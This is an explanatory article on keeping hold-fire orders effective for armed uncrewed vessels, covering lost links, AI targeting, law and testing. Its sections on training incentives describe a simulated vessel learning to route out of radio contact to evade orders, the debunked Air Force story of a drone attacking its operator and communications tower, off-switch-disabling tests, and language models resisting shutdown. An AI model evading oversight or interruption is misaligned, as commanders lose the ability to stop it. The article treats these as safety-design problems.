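One solution is for the vessel to take orders to fire from only one ship at a time. It accepts them from the frigate only after the destroyer's permission has run out and a further waiting period has passed. It then ignores any new permission from the destroyer until the frigate hands control back. It obeys a hold-fire order from either ship at any time.

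In the outage model, a vessel that switches controllers after two minutes of silence does so by mistake about 2.5 times a day because of ordinary outages. If it waits five minutes, this happens about once in 160 days, but when the commanding ship really has sunk, the vessel has no commander for those five minutes. It may need a self-defence rule to cover that period.

The new controller also needs to know which targets the old one had ruled out. The vessel should therefore keep every hold-fire order and discard every old permission to fire. The frigate's commander then has to approve each target again, which takes time but keeps the vessel from firing because of a decision that nobody aboard the frigate understands.

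The successor's location matters too. Admiral Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said in February 2026 that he could imagine a commander for robotic and autonomous systems on a strike group's staff, but that "we're not there yet" (Breaking Defense, 2026). If that commander and the successor were both aboard the carrier, a single hit could put both out of action.

A replacement on another ship or ashore would be safer but might be far away. In Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, Caudle contrasts Ukraine's successful use of uncrewed systems on land with the problem of operating them across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At that distance, the replacement would probably depend on satellites, which an enemy able to sink the destroyer may also be able to jam.

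## Can artificial intelligence on board make up for a lost link?

With good sensors and recognition software, a vessel that loses its link could keep following a target instead of firing at an old track. Artificial intelligence (AI) can therefore replace part of the target information that the link supplies. It cannot replace the commander's latest decision, which also comes over the link, because no sensor aboard can detect that the commander has changed their mind.

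Suppose a vessel has permission to sink an enemy missile boat. Its link fails, and minutes later the two governments announce a truce. The vessel's camera correctly identifies the missile boat, its radar measures an accurate position, and its missile hits, breaking the truce. Better recognition would only have made the hit more likely. The vessel would also fire if, after the link failed, its commander learned that the boat had prisoners below deck and ordered the vessel to spare it.

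The benefit of recognition software therefore depends on why commanders call off shots. If 60 of every 100 hold-fire orders correct a mistaken identity and 40 follow a change in circumstances, software that catches nine in ten of the mistakes would prevent 54 wrong shots when all 100 orders are lost, and perfect software would prevent 60.

A commander can deal with some changes in advance. If a truce is scheduled to start at noon, the vessel can use its own clock to stop firing then. In the coastguard example, the commander could have forbidden the vessel to fire on any boat with coastguard markings. But such instructions cover only the reasons to hold fire that someone thought of beforehand. The vessel could also listen for public radio announcements of a truce, but that would be another link, which an enemy could jam or imitate.

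### Drones that finish an attack alone

The closest evidence from combat comes from Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link to a drone just before it strikes. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone towards it. According to the outlet Trench Art, small quadcopters began using AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

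The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then locked onto the building with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The drone lost its signal on the way down but flew on and exploded against an outside wall.

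A pilot can call off such an attack after lock-on if the link still works. In a test the newspaper watched, an unarmed drone with a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics dived at a moving car. The pilot twice took back control at the last moment and steered the drone away. Lipa could not have done this once the Bumblebee's signal was lost. None of the published accounts describes a way to recall a drone that has lost its link, and a drone that turned away whenever its link failed would be no use against jamming.

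By summer 2025, NORDA had increased the distance at which its software can take over from 400 to 2,000 metres. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would fly for 72 seconds after lock-on, up from 14. The longer range lets the drone overcome more jammers, but if the pilot discovers a mistake during that time, nobody can correct it.

A drone can lose its link without any jamming. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the Hornet, an attack drone that Ukraine uses, can lose its Starlink connection during sharp manoeuvres or steep dives because its antenna loses the satellites. The attack itself can therefore cut the link just when the pilot might want to abort.

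The guidance seems to work well against jamming. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research organisation CSIS, says autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and it notes that precision is not very high. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claims direct hits more than 70 percent of the time, according to DroneXL's *Eric Schmidt AI drones hit 70 kill rate Ukraine* (2026). Neither figure measures how often a drone hits the wrong object.

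Technicians in Ukraine told The New York Times that AI-assisted weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

Some software also adjusts the pilot's aim. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot said that the system has learned to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that if the pilot's aim point is off a car, the system moves it onto the car. That helps in an empty field, but in a crowded harbour the nearest recognisable object could be the wrong boat.

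Humans have even less chance to correct drones that search for their own targets. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it looks for the target itself. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. The software shows what the drone could recognise, but doesn't by itself prove that no pilot had picked the target.

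### Recognising a ship at sea

CSIS lists extending this kind of autonomy to vessels as a major challenge Ukraine still faces. Some of the methods don't transfer well because the open sea lacks the landmarks they rely on. For example, Ukraine's defence ministry says long-range drones can navigate without satellites by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

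A small vessel also has a short radar range because its radar sits close to the water. The radar-horizon formula used earlier for sea-skimming missiles gives a range of about 15 kilometres for a radar 5 metres above the water detecting a boat 2 metres high. The vessel in the coastguard example had permission to fire at 18 kilometres, so with a radar that low, it would have had to fire before it could check the target itself.

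Cameras may need to be much closer to recognise a particular boat. Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan (2025), in *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification*, tested a drone's software on images from a 2023 competition in Abu Dhabi, where it had to pick out one boat from one or two decoys. The software compared each boat's shape and colours with two photographs of the target. When it labelled a boat as the target, it was right more than 99 percent of the time on both days of testing. But it recognised the target in only 54 percent of the target's appearances on one day, against 99.7 percent on the other. It worked reliably only to about 500 metres, and a human operator confirmed each identification.

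Target-recognition software whose identifications are 99 percent correct among two or three boats can be wrong far more often in a busy strait. If the software recognises its target 95 percent of the time and mistakes 1 percent of other boats for it, about 99 percent of its identifications are correct when there is one target and one other boat. With one target among 200 other boats, it makes an average of two false identifications for every 0.95 correct ones, so only about a third are correct.

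Disguise makes recognition harder. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) trained three detectors for shore cameras that protect ports. The detectors found undisguised uncrewed boats 91 to 96 percent of the time and classified them correctly 84 to 96 percent of the time. Printed patches, added digitally to the hulls, hid boats in up to 29 percent of attempts, though none of 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. An attacker can more simply use a real fishing boat, as Houthi forces have done. They have also put dummies aboard their attack boats to make them look crewed.

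Reifschneider therefore also checked whether a boat moved like the type it appeared to be. In simulated attacks, boats disguised as pleasure craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles. Flagging any boat that closed on the port faster than a set limit caught 94 to 95 percent of them. Combined with a separate speed limit, this check also flagged 12.3 percent of approaches by real pleasure craft. Reifschneider ran all these tests on computers, using recordings of the positions vessels broadcast instead of radar data.

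The coastguard boat would have failed the speed check because it was doing 35 knots, and the highest limit for any class was 29.8 knots, for passenger ferries. Port guards who get such an alert can take another look at the boat, but an uncrewed vessel that treated the alert as proof of an attack would be more likely to fire on a friendly boat.

### Can training teach a vessel to avoid orders?

Recognition software only labels what a sensor detects. Software that also steers a vessel and decides how to attack could be trained by reinforcement, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn the most points. If a hold-fire order lowers its score, training may favour actions that keep the order from arriving.

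Suppose a simulated vessel earns 10 points for sinking a target and none for an attack that a commander stops. Hold-fire orders stop one attack in five, so a vessel that stays in contact averages 8 points per attack. If the vessel approaches behind an island that blocks its radio, it cannot receive those orders. If its last permission to fire also stays in force, it averages 10. Training will then favour the route behind the island, even though nobody programmed the vessel to evade orders.

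The designers can change the scoring. If the vessel loses 10 points for a shot that breaks an order, even one it never received, the route behind the island averages 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), and staying in contact becomes the better choice. This requires the simulator to track the orders the commander sent as well as those the vessel received. What the vessel learns may not carry over to situations that training didn't include.

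A well-known story describes a more violent version. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, the society's original summary said that the AI attacked the operator because the no-go decisions were interfering with its mission. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* recounts the next part of the story, in which the drone, after further training not to kill the operator, destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

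The simulation never took place. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment." In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI* (2023), he adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. So the story is not evidence that a military AI has attacked its own communications.

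It also depends on the firing rule, because destroying the tower helps the drone only if silence counts as permission. If the drone needed a "go" for each shot, destroying the tower would also end its chance to score. Permission that expires removes most of the incentive in the same way, though software trained under that rule might instead learn to report doubtful contacts as hostile, because such reports win approval.

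### Safely interruptible agents

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to train software that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. They wanted it to learn the same behaviour as it would have without interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes their scheme. When someone presses the stop button, the software switches to a safe behaviour with probability θ, which starts below 1 so that the software can still explore what happens when it carries on, and rises towards 1 as training continues. A navy could train software this way only in a simulator, because early in training it would sometimes carry on after an order to stop.

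Whether the scheme works depends on how the program learns. Many programs keep an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward they can expect after taking an action *a* in a situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a new value:

- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), based on the best action available next.
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), based on the action the program actually takes next.

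Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action, and *γ* is the weight given to later rewards. Suppose *r* is 0, *γ* is 1, finishing an attack is worth 10, turning away is worth 0, and orders force the vessel to turn away half the time. Q-learning uses 10 every time, as if the interruptions had not happened. Sarsa uses 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so its estimate averages 5, and the vessel learns to avoid places where orders tend to reach it.

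*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this into a test in which a program can take a longer path to press a button that disables its off switch. The paper classes Q-learning as safely interruptible, but not Sarsa, nor policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and are common in robotics. A simple change can make some of the others safely interruptible too.

Other researchers extended the idea. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* applies it to groups of learning programs, where stopping one can change what the others learn. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving a program into a simulation when someone presses the button, so that it never learns that the button reduces its reward. Since then, in laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

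A vessel that is indifferent to hold-fire orders would have no incentive to evade them by hiding behind the island. Its designers would still have to reward it for staying in contact, because indifference alone gives it no reason to avoid the island so that orders can reach it.

### A separate circuit at the launcher

Engineers could avoid relying on the AI's training by fitting a simple switch between its computer and the missile's ignition circuit. The AI could request a launch, but the missile would fire only if the switch were also closed. For AI agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers keep shutdown controls outside an agent's own reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them.

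A switch that opens only when a hold-fire order arrives is a good answer to the worry that an AI might ignore the order. It doesn't solve the problem of a lost link, because the switch will stay closed if the order never arrives.

| Who or what enforces the order | Hold-fire order arrives | Hold-fire order is lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI software alone | Vessel stops if the software obeys | Vessel may fire |
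| Switch that opens on a hold-fire order | Vessel can't launch | Vessel may fire |
| Switch that stays closed only while permission is renewed | Vessel can't launch | Vessel can't launch once permission expires |

The switch also needs its own receiver, clock and way to check that messages are genuine. If orders reach it through the AI's computer, a fault there could block a hold-fire order or pass on a false renewal. The switch could share an antenna with the AI. The AI could still steer the vessel out of radio range, but if the switch needs renewals, the loss of contact would only disarm the vessel.

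On a one-way attack boat, a switch on the detonator would prevent an explosion but not a collision, so the same circuit would also have to stop the engine.

A simple switch also can't distinguish between targets. If the commander orders the vessel to spare one boat but keep firing at two others, the switch must either block every launch or allow launches and leave the AI to aim at the right boats. Engineers could make the circuit check the missile's target coordinates, but boats move, so it would need up-to-date tracks. Tracks from the AI's computer would make the circuit dependent on that computer, and tracks from another ship would have to arrive over the link.

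## What do law and military policy require, and how can compliance be tested?

No treaty or published American directive specifically requires a launcher to need constantly renewed permission to fire, although one that did would have spared the coastguard boat. The laws of war oblige commanders to call off some attacks, and American policy requires autonomous weapons to stay within limits that commanders set. How these rules apply when a link fails is largely a matter of interpretation.

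### The duty to call off an attack

The main rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. The ICRC considers the duty part of customary law, which binds every state, though its wording of the rule requires attackers only to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

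The article applies directly when an uncrewed ship fires at a port, but generally not when it fires at another ship. Most naval warfare is governed by law outside the protocol, which requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses during operations at sea.

Navies often consult the San Remo Manual of 1994 about attacks on ships. It sets out how a group of lawyers and naval experts understood the law of war at sea, and it is not a treaty. Under paragraph 46, those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to limit it to military objectives. They must also cancel or suspend the attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

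These rules protect civilians and neutrals but not the attacker's own side. If the coastguard in the example belongs to a neutral country, its boat is not a lawful target and the commander has a legal duty to try to stop the shot. If it belongs to an ally in the same war, hitting it would be friendly fire, which Article 57 doesn't cover. Gettysburg's firing at American jets was also friendly fire. Protection from friendly fire has to come from rules of engagement and safety policy.

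The law requires only feasible precautions, but these include the choice of weapon and how to use it. In the example, the commander made those choices while the link still worked. Once the hold-fire order was lost, the commander could only try other radios and warn the boat. A commander who knew that the link often failed, and could have limited the permission to fire to 20 seconds, would struggle to argue that they had taken every feasible precaution.

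Navies lawfully fire shells and homing missiles that they can't recall, so the law can't require every attack to remain stoppable until impact. But the vessel in the example fired about 80 seconds after losing its link, and its designers could have made it stop at any point during that time. Feasibility also depends on the threat, since a vessel has time to wait for renewed permission when a boat is approaching but not when a supersonic missile is.

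### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

Governments agreed more than a century ago that some weapons must disarm themselves when people lose control of them. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War had drifted into shipping lanes and sunk merchant ships. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

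The one-hour limit works like a permission that expires, but an hour would be far too long for most armed vessels. In that time, a mine drifting at 2 knots travels 2 nautical miles, while a boat doing 35 knots travels 35 and could be anywhere in an area about 300 times as large. The boat can also fire at ships from a distance.

The convention covers only mines and torpedoes, so it doesn't bind a navy that arms an uncrewed ship with missiles. The governments that wrote the rule didn't have one-way attack boats in mind, though a lawyer might argue that such a boat is a kind of torpedo and must become harmless if it misses. The convention is more useful as a precedent, since it shows that states have accepted automatic disarming as a binding duty.

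### The lost-link clause in Directive 3000.09

American policy once had an explicit rule for lost links. The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

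The 2023 version doesn't contain that clause. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new text line by line, but his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) comments only on the most significant changes and doesn't mention this one.

Dropping the clause changed less than it might seem, because a weapon that didn't meet the 2012 rule could still go ahead if three senior officials approved. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with any mode for choosing its own targets counts as autonomous and usually needs senior approval. So a vessel designed to start choosing targets when its link drops would normally still need that approval.

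The department's 2021 safety guide still recommends the old rule, but designers no longer have a binding instruction to consider a lost link in particular.

Neither version would have saved the coastguard boat, because the commander had already selected it as a target.

### End the engagement or ask an operator

Another rule in the 2023 directive could apply to the coastguard example. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version had a similar rule for time, and the 2023 version added geography. According to Scharre, this means the department can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and place.

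When the link is down, the vessel can't get more input, so it has to end the engagement once it reaches a limit. But the rule works only if someone has set a limit. In the coastguard example, the commander set a range but no time limit. The vessel fired at the permitted range, so its designers could argue that it had complied.

It is also unclear whether the rule refers to the commander's intentions at the time of approval or at the time of firing. When the vessel fired, the commander no longer intended to hit the boat, but the vessel could not receive that information. If the rule refers to intentions at approval, the vessel complied. If it refers to current intentions, no vessel with a dead link can be guaranteed to comply, and the safest way to meet the rule is to make every approval expire quickly.

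The directive's definition of "failure" includes communications degradation and jamming, so designers have to plan for both. They must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The directive doesn't quantify those levels. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this to help settle how safe a weapon must be.

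The department also softened its wording about the rules' overall effect. In 2012 it wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, but in 2023 it promised "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer wording is more honest, since no test can guarantee a weapon's behaviour, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

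An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against materiel targets. Scharre points out that this exemption is new. Previously, a supervised weapon could avoid the review only if it defended a crewed platform or installation and was located with people who could shut it down by hand.

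The exemption for uncrewed vessels is also broader in one way than the exemption for crewed ships. On a crewed ship, the weapon must be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Scharre notes that the drafters left this condition out for uncrewed vessels. A weapon that shoots at slow boats could therefore qualify, even though a commander would have several minutes to consider each shot. Scharre's examples of materiel targets include aircraft and vehicles, so a boat with a crew aboard would probably count as materiel too.

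The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to stop an engagement even when the weapon system fails. Communications degradation counts as a failure, so an uncrewed vessel whose operators can intervene only over a single link may not meet the definition. The directive doesn't settle whether such a vessel qualifies for the exemption, but a strict reviewer could conclude that it does only if it stops the engagement by itself when the link fails.

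Exempt weapons must still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. The department also requires officials to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the responsible officials can request the waiver. Experiments don't need the review. When the revised policy came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that it did not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. The publication named the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships as programmes that were still experimental. Ranger, which launched the SM-6, was one of the Overlord ships.

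Outsiders can't easily check which weapons have passed review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the process.

Critics considered the 2023 directive too permissive. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that it showed the department was serious about having policies, but called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, argued that it seemed designed to make such weapons easier to deploy. Scharre was more favourable and welcomed several additions, including the duty to account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

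Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can be satisfied without a person approving each shot. Officials have described the policy inaccurately. In 2021 an Army colonel said that it required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that the colonel was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

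### Washington's unfinished rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new rules could remain secret.

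The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable" and defines that as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either while a vessel's data link is down, so a strict reading would require some form of automatic stop. But the memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a vessel that disarms during outages is less useful in a war. The Pentagon will have to decide whether control or rapid deployment takes priority when they conflict.

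Supporters see no conflict between speed and control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* argues that AI can protect troops and make operations more precise, while commanders remain accountable for its use. Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the Pentagon should update its definitions but keep the basic framework.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. For an uncrewed ship, that software may be spread across the ship itself, a destroyer and a shore station. The proposal would give officials more reason to review and test all three together, including the links between them.

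Senator Ruben Gallego opposed a hurried rewrite, warning in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, because an ally whose citizens had died might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could attempt this by jamming a vessel just after its commander had approved a doubtful target.

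The targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 envisions AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and also favours speed. According to NDTV, the doctrine says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" and predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting. That would leave less time to discover a mistake and send a hold-fire order. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

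### The Senate's clauses on intervention

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of these safeguards into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's version of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and to have "methods for intervention or termination" and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

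A fail-safe that relies on manual control cannot help on an uncrewed ship whose link is down. The term "termination" is more useful, because a permission to fire that expires could count as a method of ending an engagement. The clause would protect more people if Congress required the method to work without communications.

The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could fill an important gap by recording harmless incidents that the public never hears about, such as a hold-fire order that reaches a vessel 40 seconds late, when the target has already sailed out of range. These records would show how often orders arrive late before any disaster occurs.

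Liang writes that the House committee's version would also require the Pentagon to update its policy, but in less detail and with more left to the department. It is uncertain whether the Senate clauses will become law. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether Congress would back a new command for autonomous warfare. Those doubts concern the command and give little indication of what will happen to the intervention clauses.

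### Two years to draft international rules

On 21 November 2026, member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva that a group of government experts should draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. The convention is a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The countries didn't decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts can recommend whether it should be.

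Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted the treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't ordered immediate negotiations on a binding text, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

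Campaigners had also wanted faster action. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

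The experts' current draft requires that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon be able to neutralise itself. If either is enough, a permission to fire that expires might comply. If the final text requires both, a navy would also need a way to reach the vessel at all times, which no radio or satellite link can guarantee.

### Finding the ways an order can fail

These rules don't include a way to check that a hold-fire order works. Engineers can begin with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for finding hazards in complex systems. They first list the losses they want to prevent, such as hitting a neutral boat. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each part sends back. For every command, they ask what would happen if it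 were missing, wrong, early or late, or ended too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

| Message | Missing | Wrong | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-fire order | Vessel fires | Order names an old track number and protects a different boat | Vessel has no such track yet and discards the order | Missile has already left |
| Permission to fire | Vessel can't defend the ship it is guarding | Vessel attacks a boat that the commander didn't choose | Launch begins while the commander is still checking the target | Vessel attacks after the situation has changed |
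| Target update | Vessel aims at a predicted position | Two boats swap labels | Sender's clock runs fast, so old data looks fresh | Vessel treats an old position as current |

A hold-fire order that arrives too early can be as dangerous as one that arrives too late. Suppose the commander forbids fire on track 2071 before the helicopter's report of that track has reached the vessel. The vessel's software finds no track 2071 and deletes the order. Ten seconds later a relay delivers the track, together with an older permission to attack it, and the vessel fires even though every part has worked as specified. The remedy is to store the order and check every new track against it. Testers can confirm the fix by sending the messages in the same sequence.

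A hold-fire order can also end too soon. If the vessel saves its firing permission to disk but keeps hold-fire orders only in temporary memory, a brief power cut could erase the orders and leave the permission in force.

STPA is useful here because several accidents with crewed weapons didn't depend on a broken part. The Patriot launchers that shot down Nathan White's F/A-18, for example, worked as designed, but the people in charge didn't realise the launchers would fire automatically. Analysts using STPA look for this kind of mismatch between what a person believes about a system and what the system is doing.

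The method doesn't give probabilities, and a team can overlook a hazard if its diagram leaves out a relay, a backup console or a software supplier. Testers can use it to decide where to look, but they still need trials to measure how long the orders take.

### Trials with a deliberately bad link

The directive requires testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who take countermeasures, so a trial over a perfect link would not be enough. A trial of the whole hold-fire chain could work like this:

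1. Engineers replace the missile with a dummy that records when its ignition circuit receives power.
2. They connect the radios through a device that can delay, corrupt or block messages, so that they can create an outage of any length.
3. A commander approves a target. At a moment the crew doesn't expect, testers send someone on the network a report that the target is friendly.
4. Synchronised clocks record when the report arrives, when the commander orders hold fire, when the vessel's radio receives the order and when the ignition circuit becomes safe.
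5. The team repeats the trial with different outages, relays, targets and numbers of vessels.

The four times show where a delay occurs. In a trial like the Gettysburg incident, almost five minutes would pass between the report and the order, and a faster radio wouldn't shorten that delay. If the radio receives the order promptly but the ignition circuit stays live, the fault is in the vessel's software or wiring. A test that ended when the radio received the order would miss that fault.

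Testers should report the longest delays as well as the average, and they should try to make the delays longer. They could start an outage just before the commander sends the hold-fire order, fill the network with video from ten vessels, or restart the vessel's computer while the order is in transit. In an afternoon, testers can arrange a combination of problems that random trials would rarely produce. If a crowded network, a failed relay and a computer restart each occur independently in one trial in 20, all three will coincide, on average, in only one trial in 8,000.

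Such trials show how bad a delay can get. To estimate how often such delays will happen, the team also needs trials with randomly timed orders and outages like those it expects in service.

Some of the trials should end with a real order to fire. A vessel with a broken launcher would pass every hold-fire test, and the directive specifically rejects making weapons safe by never engaging targets. The results should include how often the vessel failed to fire when it should have, especially if it uses a permission to fire that expires.

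### What 3,000 successful trials can show

Suppose a vessel obeys the hold-fire order in all *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is 0.999^3000, or just under 5 percent. The chance is even smaller at higher failure rates, so testers who see no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. With no failures in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*.

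Even one failure makes the task considerably harder.

| Failures during the trials | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

The team has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If it kept adding trials after each failure until the result looked good enough, the 95 percent figure would no longer hold.

The same calculation applies to delays. After 3,000 random trials, the team can be 95 percent confident that the longest delay it recorded is at least as long as 999 out of 1,000 delays under those conditions. The remaining one in 1,000 could be much longer, like the hour-long Starlink outage.

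At five minutes each, 3,000 trials would take 250 hours, which is feasible with a dummy missile but not with real ones. Testing an expiring permission can be much quicker because it needs no ship or radio. Engineers can put the launcher's switch on a bench, stop the renewals and check that the ignition circuit loses power on time. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 of these trials would take 25 hours. They cover only the switch and its clock, which are the parts that have to work when the link is lost.

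These figures apply only to the conditions tested. Suppose one hold-fire order in 100 goes out under a type of jamming that the trials never included, and all of those orders arrive too late. Even if the failure rate in all other conditions is 1 in 1,000, the overall rate is about 1 in 91. Splitting the trials among several conditions helps to find such weaknesses but gives less evidence about each condition. If the team runs 600 trials in each of five conditions without a failure, it can support only the claim that the failure rate in any one condition is below about 1 in 200.

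The trials also have to be independent. If the software follows the same steps each time, repeating one scenario 3,000 times reveals little more than running it once. Human crews are even harder to test, because they soon learn to expect the hold-fire order. A navy might manage 30 trials with crews who didn't expect it. If all 30 succeeded, the result would support a failure rate below about 1 in 10.

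A software update can make earlier test results out of date. The directive requires retesting after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, but it also requires that engineers be able to reprogram AI weapons rapidly. A navy that updates its vessels every week can't repeat 250 hours of sea trials each time. It could reduce the problem by keeping the launcher's switch separate from the AI, so that AI updates don't change the switch's software.

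Navies also need to keep collecting data once the vessels are in service, because crews, enemies and networks change. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and KJZZ doesn't identify any of them as an uncrewed ship.

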